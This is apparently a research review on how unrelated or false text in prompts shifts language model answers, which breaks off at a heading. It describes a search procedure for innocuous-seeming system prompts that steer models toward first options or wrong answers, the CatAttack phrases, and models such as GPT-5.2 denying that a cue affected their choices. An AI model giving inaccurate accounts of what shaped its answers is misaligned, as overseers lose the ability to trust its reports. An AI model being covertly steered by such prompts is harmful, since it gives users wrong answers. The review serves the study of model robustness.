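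The first paper, *Early Results* (2023), gave GPT-4 a list of false sums of single digits, followed by an unfinished one, as in "6+3=10. 1+3=18. 5+6=13. 6+7=4. 7+4=". The lists contained between 0 and 1,024 false sums, and GPT-4 completed 100 prompts of each length. The number of wrong completions rose as the list grew to 32 sums, fell, and then rose again until the list reached 1,024 sums, but it never exceeded 38 out of 100. A model that continued the pattern would have been wrong every time, so GPT-4 still completed most of the sums correctly, even after 1,024 false ones.

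The follow-up, *Research Report: Incorrectness Cascades (Corrected)*, used GPT-3.5 and simple questions with two possible answers, such as whether apples are red or blue. The prompt contained up to ten earlier questions, each with a wrong answer that appeared to come from the model. Under most of the ten system messages tested, one or two wrong answers made little difference, but after ten the model answered about 70% of the questions incorrectly. When the system message was an instruction to be as accurate as it had been before, the model answered more than 90% incorrectly after four wrong answers.

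The difference between 38% and 70% could have several causes besides the model. Wrong answers to two-option questions follow an easy rule (pick the other word), while the false sums had random results. The wrong answers in the second test also looked like the model's own answers. In both tests, the false statements were examples of the same task as the final question, so a model could take them as instructions for how to answer. A single wrong equation before a moral choice isn't an example of how to make that choice.

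More recent evidence covers false answers on a different subject. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports how accurately Google's Gemma 3 27B answered questions with no earlier text and after several kinds of context. These included a conversation about chakras, the energy centers of some spiritual traditions, and "opposite day", a game of giving the opposite of the right answer. The table shows the reported accuracy in percent.

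| Questions | No earlier text | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation | Opposite day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 11.8 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not given | 45.5 |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not given | 0 | not given |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong but still answered 95% of the general questions correctly. The large drops in accuracy were mostly on questions about the conversation's subject, although accuracy on questions about the model's identity also fell by almost 27 points. Opposite day shows that Gemma can get general questions wrong too when the context sets a rule that covers them.

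The table compares each conversation against a baseline with no text, so the false claims did not necessarily cause the four-point loss on general facts. A truthful conversation of the same length might have lowered the score just as much.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) shows why a truthful control matters, though its false facts were in the training data rather than the prompt. The researchers trained one copy of a Gemma model on false facts and another on true ones, then had each choose cards in 300 rounds of a game. The copy trained on false facts picked the card that matched the falsehood 26 times, compared with 8 times for the other copy, but it also made more errors overall, 95 compared with 32. That card accounted for 27% of the first copy's errors and 25% of the second's, so the first copy had mostly become worse at the game in general. Accuracy fell after truthful training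 too, so if the researchers had compared the first copy only with the untrained model, they would have attributed to falsehood some damage that any further training might do.

### Invented surveys and other persuasive cues

In their main study, Blandfort and colleagues tested text that bears directly on the decision. They gave five models seven kinds of cue, each in two versions, one favoring each option, and ran most models both with and without reasoning. The cues shifted choice rates by an average of 15.0 percentage points on the life-saving questions, 17.7 on BBQ, and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral problems such as whether an injured footballer should play an important match. These averages measure the size of the shifts regardless of direction, and are 5 to 14 times the noise floor.

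Only two of the seven cues, the survey and the hearsay, make a claim about the world that could be false. The table shows the results for each cue on the life-saving questions. The last column gives the share of statistically significant shifts that went against the cue (the researchers call these shifts "backfires").

| Cue | Average shift (points) | Backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Three sample decisions | 21.1 | 9.0% |
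| Role-play ("You are a poor person.") | 18.8 | 5.0% |
| What a helpful and thoughtful AI would favor | 16.2 | 31.4% |
| What would make the user happy | 15.6 | 8.1% |
| What the user would prefer | 15.6 | 10.1% |
| A recent survey | 10.7 | 30.9% |
| Something the user heard somewhere | 6.7 | 37.5% |

The two factual claims had the smallest effects and were among the cues most likely to backfire. The user's wish contains no evidence about whom to save, yet it shifted choices more than the survey did. These models therefore seem to respond more to requests than to reported facts. The survey had more effect than the hearsay, which is what we would expect if models give more weight to better evidence. But the survey came before the question and the hearsay came after it, so the difference may be due to their positions.

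The experiment can't show whether it matters that the survey is invented, because the model can't check whether the survey is real. A test of belief would have to vary something the model can assess, such as the survey's size, its source or its agreement with known facts.

### When a claim has the opposite effect

Across all seven cues, backfires made up 17.7% of the significant shifts on the life-saving questions, 10.5% on BBQ, and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. The researchers attribute the low rate on DailyDilemmas to its design, in which cues favor a value such as honesty and the options don't name that value.

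Most of the backfires come from certain models. Without reasoning, 75% of GPT-5.2's significant shifts on the life-saving questions went against the cue, compared with 3.1% of DeepSeek's. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 saved the rich in 26% of its baseline replies, 16% after a survey in favor of the rich, and 12% after a survey in favor of the poor. Both surveys moved its answers towards the poor, so it can't simply have treated them as true and followed the majority.

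In a small pilot on wildfire evacuation, GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose between sending buses to a public housing zone and to a wealthier area called Country Club Heights. At baseline it chose the wealthier area 14% of the time. A survey favoring that area raised the rate to 48%, but a survey favoring public housing also raised it, to 33%. The pilot tested only one pair of populations, with more people in the wealthier area, so the surveys may have drawn the model's attention to the group sizes.

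The models' reasoning suggests that some backfires happen because the model objects to the cue on principle. On the life-saving questions, models often described a cue as unfair or discriminatory and then chose the other group. When choosing between rich and poor people, they could reject a cue favoring the poor by appealing to the number of lives, and a cue favoring the rich by appealing to fairness. On BBQ, however, DeepSeek's reasoning contained such objections in only about 5% of its backfires.

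### What models report about the cue

Blandfort and colleagues also asked two models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had affected their choice. Another model sorted the answers. Of the 5,200 backfire trials, 5,100 came from GPT-5.2 and 100 from DeepSeek. In 78% of all 5,200, the model identified the cue and denied that it had any effect, but DeepSeek said in 92% of its trials that the cue had affected its choice.

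The researchers read the 78% as a conflict between what a model reports and what it does, but it is not the share of false self-reports. They counted every trial in a condition where the overall choice rate had shifted against the cue, including trials where the cue changed nothing. If a cue lowers a choice rate by 15 points, it may have changed only 15 choices in 100, and a denial would be correct in the other 85. In one printed example, GPT-5.2 denies any effect and explains that it saved three people instead of two. It almost always saves the larger group on questions about age, so it would probably have made the same choice without the cue.

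GPT-5.2 was less likely to report an effect when it had moved against the cue than when the cue had worked as intended. On BBQ, it acknowledged an effect in 25% of the trials where the cue backfired and 79% of those where it worked. On the life-saving questions, the figures were 17% and 31%. GPT-5.2 was not asked in the follow-up whether it thought the survey was real, so these answers don't show whether it believed the claim.

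### False claims about facts

It is easier to test whether a model believes a false claim when the claim contradicts a known fact, because a model that has learned the fact can reject the claim. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports such a test on a small model, Minerva-7B. The test used 25 facts and introduced a falsehood about each in five ways, giving 125 prompts. Minerva answered 29 of these incorrectly (23.2%, 95% confidence interval 16.7% to 31.3%), but it answered all 20 control prompts with true premises correctly.

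Minerva resisted a falsehood when the prompt stated it openly and then asked for the truth. It was much more likely to accept one when the question presupposed it and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The facts were the same in every version, so the difference can't come from some facts being harder. A model can therefore answer as if a claim were true even when it can identify the claim as false under another prompt. This may matter in ordinary use, where people rarely ask a model to check their assumptions. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a student who asks for help with a half-finished solution that contains a mistake.

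When a model can't check a claim, it can still consider who is making it and why. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. Both models adjusted their estimates less after deliberate advice from another player than after secretly seeing that player's answer, which is sensible because advice may be meant to mislead. But on 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube, models' judgments correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with those of a rational listener who allows for the speaker's motives. An invented survey in a prompt gives even less information about its source than an advertisement does.

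### Comparing the sizes

The numbers in these experiments can't be ranked directly because they measure different things. Gemma's losses are in accuracy and Minerva's 23.2% is an error rate, but a choice between two groups has no right answer, so a shift in that choice can't be counted as an error. The models also range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to GPT-5.2.

One comparison does hold the model, the choice and the reasoning setting constant. When GPT-5.2 reasoned about rich and poor people, the wrong equation moved its choices by about 11 points. The survey in favor of the rich moved them by 10 points and the survey in favor of the poor by 14, both in the opposite direction from the equation. So an irrelevant falsehood had an effect about as large as that of a claim about the decision itself. Blandfort and colleagues print these survey results because no other cue for this choice had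 such unequal effects in its two directions, so a typical relevant claim may well have moved GPT-5.2 less. The texts also differed in position, with the surveys before the question and the equation after it.

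## Can unrelated text be selected to push answers in a chosen direction?

Testing hundreds of texts and keeping the most effective one shows how large an effect a text can have on a model, whereas adding a random string to a prompt shows the effect of a typical string. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) ran such a search in *Spurious Prompts*, looking for prompts that appear unrelated to the task. The best prompts for making a model pick the first answer option succeeded more than 99% of the time. One prompt with this effect is about breath in a cold cave, but it also hints heavily at the first option, so it is less unrelated than it looks.

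### The typical string and the best string

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, tested random strings and the best-performing ones among them on the same tasks, with models that are now old. They gave each model a text to classify, such as a film review, and put a short string between the text and the place for the label. With the ordinary string "Answer:", GPT-2 XL classified 50.3% of texts correctly on average over nine tasks. Random strings lowered this average to 45.1%, but using the best of 160 random strings for each task raised it to 61.5%.

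Simple statistics explain much of this gap. Suppose that the effect of a string on accuracy follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ strings then has an expected effect of

$$\mu + c_n\sigma,$$

where $c_n$ is about 1.5 for 10 strings and 2.7 for 160. If strings have no effect on average and $\sigma$ is 5 points, the best of 160 gains about 13 points. The result depends on how many strings somebody tried, so a researcher who tries several informally and reports the most striking one has also run a search.

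Chance also inflates the winning string's score. Lu and colleagues scored each string on 64 labelled examples. If all 160 strings had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 67%. A text chosen by search therefore needs a final test on new questions, which Lu and colleagues gave it.

Researchers can also select text by studying the model instead of by trial and error. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) describes contentless phrases built from words known to trigger particular operations in an early question-answering model. Four such phrases together cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Phrases built from words that had little influence on the model cut it only to 27.1%, so most of the drop came from the choice of words rather than from adding a phrase at all.

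### How the search works

Batorski and colleagues searched for whole system messages, in five steps.

1. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 candidates. For school arithmetic, its instructions ask for prompts of about 45 to 180 words with a mysterious or ritual tone and no mention of mathematics. Each prompt must still direct the assistant to answer the user's question.
2. A filter rejects every candidate that contains a forbidden word. The list for mathematics includes "number", "equation" and "calculator".
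3. The model under test answers a batch of training questions with each candidate as its system message. The score is the share of correct answers.
4. Qwen3.5-27B writes 24 variations on the five best candidates, which go through the same filter and a new batch of mostly fresh questions. Three rounds of this bring the total to about 96 candidates.
5. The five best candidates compete on a separate validation set, and the winner goes on to test questions that played no part in the search.

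The search needs only the model's answers, so anyone who can send prompts to a model could run it. The result depends somewhat on the size of the model that writes the candidates. With the winning prompt, Qwen3.5-27B solved 92.0% of the arithmetic problems when it wrote the candidates itself and 79.3% when the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 wrote them.

### Results on accuracy

The researchers tested four open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on seven benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH500 (harder mathematics), MedQA (medical exams), OpenBookQA (basic science), MuSR (murder mysteries), GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They compared the searched prompts with seven general methods, including zero-shot chain-of-thought, which asks the model to think step by step, and with PromptWizard, a program that writes a prompt for a particular benchmark. The table shows average percent accuracy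 across the seven benchmarks. The "universal" prompt is a single prompt used for all seven benchmarks, and the researchers searched for a separate one for each model.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Best general method | PromptWizard | Spurious prompts | Universal spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.84 | 43.84 | 39.61 | 42.74 | 41.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.93 | 37.91 | 34.12 | 37.70 | 34.26 |
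| OLMo-3-7B | 49.35 | 49.40 | 58.13 | 57.77 | 53.61 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.79 | 60.07 | 67.99 | 73.24 | 73.26 |

The two small models gained little or nothing. On Llama, the spurious prompts did slightly worse than the best general method, and the universal prompt did worse than six of the seven general methods. The two bigger models gained a lot, and on Qwen3.5-27B the spurious prompts beat PromptWizard by five points.

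The comparison may overstate the advantage of the spurious prompts, because the researchers limited every reply to 256 tokens. A model that writes out a long solution can reach that limit before it gives an answer, and a prompt that discourages explanation makes this less likely. The scores are consistent with this. On school arithmetic, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 47% with analogical prompting, which makes a model recall similar problems first, and 54% with step-back prompting, which makes it recall general principles first. It scored 83% with chain-of-thought and 92% with the spurious prompt. On OpenBookQA, where questions need little working, all the methods scored between 92% and 96%. Batorski and colleagues do not report how many replies reached the limit, so the size of this effect is unknown.

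The universal prompt for Qwen3.5-27B is further evidence of this. Titled "Output Filter Directive", it instructs the model to give only the result, without any context, justification or explanation. The prompt doesn't mention any school subject, but an instruction to answer briefly is relevant when long replies lose marks.

### Steering towards a chosen answer

For the steering tests, the researchers changed the search's score to reward first options, wrong answers, or numbers of a certain kind instead of correct answers. They compared the winning spurious prompts with direct commands such as "Always pick the first answer". Each cell shows the percentage of cases in which the model did what the researchers wanted, first with the direct command and then with the spurious prompt.

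| Goal and benchmark | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option, GPQA | 51.1 / 68.2 | 63.3 / 63.9 | 71.1 / 69.7 | 92.2 / 99.7 |
| First option, OpenBookQA | 83.0 / 82.8 | 35.2 / 81.5 | 24.4 / 73.7 | 89.9 / 99.9 |
| First option, MMLU-Pro | 28.4 / 59.0 | 51.5 / 70.6 | 35.9 / 58.0 | 89.0 / 99.0 |
| Wrong answer, GPQA | 75.7 / 81.5 | 81.1 / 79.3 | 79.0 / 79.3 | 71.1 / 72.2 |
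| Wrong answer, OpenBookQA | 63.4 / 63.9 | 57.8 / 54.9 | 86.6 / 46.4 | 92.0 / 81.0 |
| Wrong answer, MMLU-Pro | 77.8 / 78.2 | 86.3 / 85.7 | 82.9 / 85.0 | 82.9 / 86.5 |
| Even number, GSM8K | 70.8 / 75.2 | 66.5 / 68.6 | 77.9 / 72.6 | 89.5 / 68.9 |
| Prime number, GSM8K | 13.4 / 14.4 | 13.8 / 15.0 | 16.9 / 14.8 | 65.7 / 15.4 |
| Number below 10, GSM8K | 21.8 / 28.0 | 22.7 / 30.6 | 40.5 / 35.2 | 78.0 / 18.3 |

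Steering towards the first option clearly worked. The spurious prompt beat the direct command in 10 of 12 cases, and Qwen3.5-27B picked the first option at least 99% of the time.

The spurious prompt for wrong answers may have done no more than make Qwen3.5-27B guess on GPQA. The model was wrong 72.2% of the time with that prompt, and guessing among GPQA's four options would be wrong 75% of the time. On OpenBookQA, however, the spurious prompt raised the same model's rate of wrong answers to 81%, from about 4% with the accuracy prompt, which is more than guessing would produce. With the direct command, the rate was 92%.

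The table has no neutral baseline, and the arithmetic results can't be interpreted without one because some problems have an even or prime answer whatever the prompt says. With the spurious prompts, four very different models gave prime answers between 14.4% and 15.4% of the time. That is what we would expect if the prompts did nothing and about 15% of the problems had prime answers. Qwen3.5-27B could give far more primes, and did so 65.7% of the time when told to. Direct instructions were weaker than spurious prompts in only 6 of 12 cases on these number tasks, although Batorski and colleagues write that they were usually weaker.

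Other unrelated text seems to cause errors in reasoning models. *Adding an Spurious Phrase Makes Models Fail 3x More Often* (2025), a blog post, describes CatAttack, which adds seemingly harmless phrases to a problem. The phrases made reasoning models answer incorrectly up to three times more often and reason for longer. But raising the error rate is easier than steering a model to a particular answer.

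### How unrelated are the prompts?

The prompt that steers models to the first option casts the model as the "Sentinel of the First Breath" in a cave where only the first breath is visible. It states that only the first option counts and that the reply should be the letter of the first breath. A person could easily work out what to do from this. The prompt for wrong answers describes a loom on which the thread that fits the pattern is a trap, and directs the model to choose the option that looks like a mistake. The prompt for prime numbers calls for a result that can't be arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces, which is close to a definition of a prime.

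These hints are deliberate. The model that wrote the first-option prompts was told the goal and given suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path". It was only forbidden to state the goal openly. Lu and colleagues' strings were random, so they are better evidence that text can have an effect when nobody has put a message into it. However, the models they tested were old, and the string came right before the label.

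The prompts for accuracy contain fewer hints, but many describe the same kind of choice as the exam. One describes four figures, only one of which has a solid shadow, and asks for the letter of that shadow. Another, for the murder mysteries, tells the model to "Identify the correct vector", although the search discouraged requests for a correct answer. The prompts for MATH500 come closest to being irrelevant. The one for Qwen3.5-27B asks for a description of a scribe copying a forbidden text by candlelight, and its only link to the task is a final line for the answer. The model solved 46% of the problems with this prompt, compared with 34% with the best general method. It solved 50.7% with the plain "Output Filter Directive", so the scribe scene was not necessary for the improvement.

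Batorski and colleagues tested for irrelevance by comparing each prompt with a description of the benchmark. They turned both texts into lists of numbers (vectors $u$ and $v$) by averaging a model's internal representation of each text, and calculated the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The spurious prompts were about as dissimilar to the benchmark descriptions as random text, such as a request for a field note on restoring a lighthouse lens. Together with the word filter, this is good evidence that the prompts don't contain hidden descriptions of mathematics or medicine. This evidence doesn't cover the steering prompts, because the researchers did not compare "the first breath" with "pick the first option". A better test would be to show the prompts to people who don't know the goal and ask them to guess it.

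A second control replaced most of the prompt with gibberish. The instructions called for 65% to 90% gibberish tokens in the first candidate prompts and 65% to 80% in the variations. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with the best gibberish prompt and 54.4% with the best readable one. Steering towards the first option fell from 99.7% to 56.7%, which suggests that it had depended on the meaning of the text. Steering towards wrong answers also fell, from 72.2% to 63.3%.

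The researchers conclude that structure alone can improve accuracy, but the gibberish prompts still contain English instructions. The printed example for accuracy includes "Pick the mark", "One char" and "Do not write more". If the readable and gibberish prompts both help because they keep replies short, they should help about equally, as they did for Qwen3.5-27B. The experiment lacks a control prompt with these instructions and no gibberish. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, improved performance with a different sort of "gibberish", made by deleting words from worked examples of the task. The remaining words still come from the task, although the result looks meaningless.

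For the smaller models, the gibberish results are mixed and uncertain. The scores imply that the GPQA test had only 90 questions, so a difference of three points is about three questions. The paper also uses too low a baseline for two models. For Llama, gibberish scored 29.3% and the paper lists the best general method at 28.9%, but another method in its main results scored 40.0%. For OLMo, gibberish scored 35.6% and the listed best is 25.6%, but another method scored 34.4%.

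Another test separated the parts of a prompt, using Qwen3.5-0.8B on the murder mysteries. The model scored close to chance when the prompt specified only the answer format. Adding a duty, a tone of voice and a role raised the score substantially, so the format alone does not explain the effect on this model. But the duty was to file the one card that matched, which is again an instruction to choose one option. The researchers did not try replacing it with a duty that involved no choice.

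The results tables also don't show how the first 24 candidates performed on average. Readers could use that average to separate the effect of selection from the effect of any strange prompt that calls for a short answer. In the 2018 study, the phrases without trigger words served this purpose.

### Transfer to other models and tasks

Batorski and colleagues also tried OLMo's prompts on other benchmarks and models, where most did poorly. With its own arithmetic prompt, OLMo scored 89.7% on GSM8K. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 37.8% with that prompt, compared with 53.2% with its own. OLMo's prompt for medical questions lowered OLMo's arithmetic score to 14.2%. The researchers attribute such failures to highly specific interactions between model, benchmark and prompt.

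Some of the failures probably have a simpler cause, a mismatch in answer format. Medical questions have lettered options and arithmetic problems don't, so an instruction to answer with a letter would ruin an arithmetic score. OLMo's prompts transferred well between the two mathematics benchmarks, where the answers have the same form, and the MATH500 prompt gave 84.8% on GSM8K. The universal prompts, which allow for both letters and values, also worked across all seven benchmarks for Qwen3.5-27B. Prompts transferred poorly between models, which suggests that an attacker would often have to repeat the search for each model.

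## How can text without meaning change an answer?

A language model uses every token in the prompt to calculate its answer, including irrelevant ones, so an added string always changes the model's internal numbers, if only slightly. This explains why a string can change an answer, but not why it changes some answers and not others, or why a wrong equation moved GPT-5.2 towards the larger group.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. The evidence for two of them, copying from the prompt and shifts in a model's activations, includes experiments that altered a model's internals. The evidence for the rest comes from changing prompts or from correlations. Almost all of the evidence concerns questions with right answers, so applying any of these explanations to the choice between rich and poor people is an extrapolation.

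### What an added token does

These models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers. In the part of the layer that researchers call attention, each token gathers information from itself and the tokens before it. The model compares the token's query vector $q$ with the key vector $k_j$ of every available token $j$, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

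$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the value vector $v_j$ contains the information that token $j$ passes on. The output $o$ is a weighted average of these value vectors. Each layer runs this calculation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

Suppose a question has ten tokens. The word "poor" has a score of 4 and the other nine tokens have a score of 0, so "poor" gets $e^4/(e^4+9)$, or 86% of the weight. Now add 100 random tokens, each with a score of −3. Each gets less than 0.1% of the weight, but together they get 7%, and the share of "poor" falls to 80%. With 10,000 such tokens, it would fall to 10%. A model can avoid this by giving irrelevant tokens lower scores. At −8 each, 10,000 tokens would together take only 5% of the weight, and "poor"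 would keep 82%.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, divide the effect into two parts. If the original tokens keep a share $\lambda$ of the weight, the new output is

$$o_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, o + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{added}} a_i v_i.$$

The first term is the old output at reduced strength ($\lambda$ is 0.93 in the example with 100 tokens). The second is the information from the added tokens, which can add up even when no single token gets much weight. The formula is exact only in the first layer, because in later layers the vectors of the question's own tokens may already contain information from the string.

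Added text also moves other tokens to new positions. In many recent models, attention depends on the distance between two tokens. A string between the system message and the question increases the distance between them but doesn't change the distances within the question. A string after the question increases the distance between the question and the reply.

### Close calls and firm answers

How much these changes matter depends on how close the decision was. If a string adds $s$ to the log-odds of an option that had probability $p$, the new probability is

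$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+s\right)}}.$$

A shift of +0.5 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but raises 95% only to 97%. A shift of −0.5 lowers them to 38% and 92%. When a model always gives its most likely answer, a shift of this size can flip a near-tie, but flipping a 95% answer would take a shift of about −2.9.

One simple theory is that an added string shifts the model slightly on every question and changes its answer when it was nearly undecided. Zhang and colleagues tested part of this with GPT-5.4 on all 1,690 of their exam questions. They measured the model's uncertainty on a question as $s_{i0}(1-s_{i0})$, where $s_{i0}$ is its accuracy without added text. This is 0.25 when the model is right half the time and 0 when it is always right or always wrong. They then calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, between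 this uncertainty and the change in accuracy after adding pseudo-words.

A model's uncertainty without the added text predicted the size of the change, with a correlation of 0.66, but was almost unrelated to its direction. The 0.66 is too high because the researchers used the same 20 baseline answers to calculate both the uncertainty and the change. If a model that is right 95% of the time happens to get only 16 of 20 right, it looks more uncertain than it is, and its accuracy with the added text will also seem to have changed more than it did. When the researchers measured uncertainty and change on separate answers, the correlation fell to 0.21. They estimate that noise would have reduced even a perfect correlation to about 0.43, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.21, though far from perfect.

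Uncertain questions have more room to change. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis in log-odds, and the correlation was again 0.21. They also simulated an experiment in which every question received the same log-odds shift of −0.19, their estimate of the overall effect. In 200 simulations, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04. A uniform shift therefore doesn't fit the data, and it also couldn't explain why answers to some questions improved while others got worse.

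However, the log-odds analysis can't show that firm answers resist the string. If accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99.7%, the log-odds change by −1.1, but a model would usually get 20 out of 20 at either rate, so the experiment would usually miss the change. It could therefore find a link between uncertainty and the string's effect even if the string moved the log-odds of close and firm questions by equally large random amounts. A simulation with random shifts would be a better comparison than one with a fixed shift. Researchers could also read the exact probabilities from an open model.

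GPT-5.4's changes seem to depend on whether the model itself is unsure, not on whether the question is ambiguous. Three other models flagged questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and the number of flags predicted neither the size nor the direction of GPT-5.4's changes. This fits the finding that different models change their answers on different questions. But uncertainty might not cause the changes. A long calculation gives a model more chances to make a mistake, with or without a string in the prompt, and that could explain both the uncertainty and the changes.

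### Are strong preferences more sensitive?

Blandfort and colleagues suggest the apparent opposite, that stronger preferences are more sensitive to noise. In their test of whose lives to save, nonsense text changed GPT-5.2's choices only when it chose between rich and poor people, the only pair in which it strongly preferred one group.

The two ideas may be compatible because they concern different measures. Blandfort and colleagues average the choice rate over 100 combinations of group sizes, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty on one question at a time. On age, GPT-5.2 firmly picks the larger group on nearly every question, so on average it saves each group about half the time. On wealth, it has a strong average preference for the poor, saving them 74% of the time, but it saved them only about 40% of the time when they were the smaller group. Some of those choices may have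 been very close. If so, the string changed them because they were close, and the strong average preference is a coincidence.

The 40% could also be an average of firm choices. GPT-5.2 might always save the poor when they are outnumbered by one or two, and never when the gap is wider. In that case, only the combinations near that boundary would be close decisions.

The tasks also differ. GPT-5.4 answered exam questions after a very long text, with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.2 was given a short text and reasoned about a question with no right answer.

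To decide between the two ideas, a researcher could repeat each combination of group sizes a few hundred times with added text and a few hundred times without it. Separate baseline runs would show how close each choice is. If the effect depends on closeness, a string should shift GPT-5.2's answer about five young and five old people as much as its answer about four poor and five rich people, provided the two choices are equally close. If strong preferences are more sensitive to added text, the choice about wealth should shift more.

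### Copying from the prompt

A model tends to give a token a higher probability if that token has already appeared in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant. Niu and colleagues named this contextual entrainment. A single random word is enough to cause it. For example, putting "Promotion" before a question about the inside of a mango made "Promotion" a more likely answer. The distracting words usually started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and a mention in the prompt could multiply these by 10 to 100. Even an increase this large often leaves the top answer unchanged.

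Niu and colleagues then searched for the attention heads responsible in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 of them. They trained a mask that switched heads off by setting their output to zero. The training rewarded a wide gap between the scores of the right answer and the distracting word, and penalized switching off many heads. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 heads, which they tested on facts not used in the search. In the normal model, mentioning another capital raised that capital's average score from 8.75 to 12.99 and its average rank among possible next tokens from about 1,757th to 38th. With the 36 heads off, the same mention raised the score only from 7.87 to 8.01. Switching them off lowered the model's results on spelling and translation by at most three points.

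Switching these heads off nearly removed the effect, which is strong evidence that they cause it. But the set of heads differed by type of question, from 30 heads for questions about languages to 110 for questions about which company makes a product. Switching the heads off also did more than undo the distraction. The right capital ended up 13.2 points ahead of the distracting one, compared with 10.8 when the normal model saw no distracting text. Liu and Chu also traced the copying of whole sentences to a small share of heads (2% to 4%).

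Larger models copy some text less and other text more. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured entrainment, the increase in a distracting word's score, in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve $E(N) = aN^b$, where $E$ is entrainment and $N$ is the number of parameters. A positive exponent $b$ means larger models copy more.

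| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Kind of text | Exponent $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | False and relevant | −0.330 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | True and related | −0.135 |
| "The water is warm." | True and unrelated | +0.091 |
| "Calculator." | Random word | +0.217 |

According to these curves, a model a hundred times larger copies a random word 2.7 times as strongly and a relevant falsehood about a fifth as strongly. From the smallest model to the largest, the measured effect of a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97, while the effect of a relevant falsehood fell from 9.69 to 2.30. A second family of models, Pythia, showed the same two trends.

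Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models get better both at repeating patterns from the prompt and at rejecting text that conflicts with what they have learned. A random word doesn't conflict with anything they have learned, so only the tendency to repeat affects it. Liu and Chu tested whole sentences with a meaning, so this would also explain why they found that entrainment falls with model size. But Kukreja and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, so the two tendencies are an interpretation, and they tested no model above 13 billion parameters. An increase of 1.97 multiplies the odds of a word by about seven, which will rarely make "Calculator" the answer to a question about Germany.

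Copying alone can't explain most of the shifts in choices and exam answers. A choice between "A" and "B" depends on the ratio of their probabilities, which is

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{(z_A - z_B)/T}.$$

The scores of other tokens don't appear in this formula. If the prompt contains "grfogdm" or the number 111 and copying makes those tokens more likely, "A" and "B" lose probability in the same proportion, so the choice between them stays the same. Zhang and colleagues used pseudo-words to minimize overlap with the questions and answers, but accuracy on individual questions still changed. They conclude that copying is not enough to explain the change. Copying may still contribute in some cases, since a random string might contain a capital A, or a model might copy a stray digit into a calculation.

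### Activation shifts from repeated symbols

Shi and colleagues found that meaningless tokens can improve answers. They tested six models with a row of slashes between the system message and a math problem. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose in all six, by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

They trace this to the first layer. Identical slashes have nearly identical value vectors, so the second term in the formula pushes the attention output in a single direction. The output goes to a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and contains many internal values, or activations, close to zero. With the slashes in the prompt, fewer activations were near zero and more were large. Based on a correlation, the researchers suggest that this helps because digits, operators and conjunctions, which matter in mathematics, have an unusually high share of near-zero activations.

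To test the explanation, the researchers removed the slashes and directly moved some near-zero activations in the first layer further from zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.4% of the MATH-500 problems without any change, 75.0% with slashes and 73.4% with the edit. Llama 3.1 8B solved 43.0%, 44.9% and 45.8% under the same conditions. These results show that changing the activations can improve performance, but the slashes may work differently, since two different changes can both raise a score by a point or two. An edit of the same size to other activations would have been a useful control. The researchers also adjusted the strength of the edit, which helps only within a certain range.

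The effect also depends on which character is used, where it is placed, and how often it is repeated. In one model, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 75.0% with slashes between the system message and the problem, but fell to 69.6% with slashes at the start and 51.2% with slashes at a random place. With slashes at the end, the model repeated them and solved no problems. Too many slashes lowered accuracy sharply. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, slashes raised accuracy from 63.6% to 66.8%, while question marks lowered it to 58.2%.

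Repeating "he" 55 times also helped, so the benefit seems to come from repetition rather than a lack of meaning. The explanation therefore fits pseudo-words poorly, because they differ from one another. Shi and colleagues found that a random sentence, whose tokens also differ, changes the attention output less uniformly. They saw a regular drop in attention to the original prompt only in the first layer, not in the second or third.

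### Shorter reasoning

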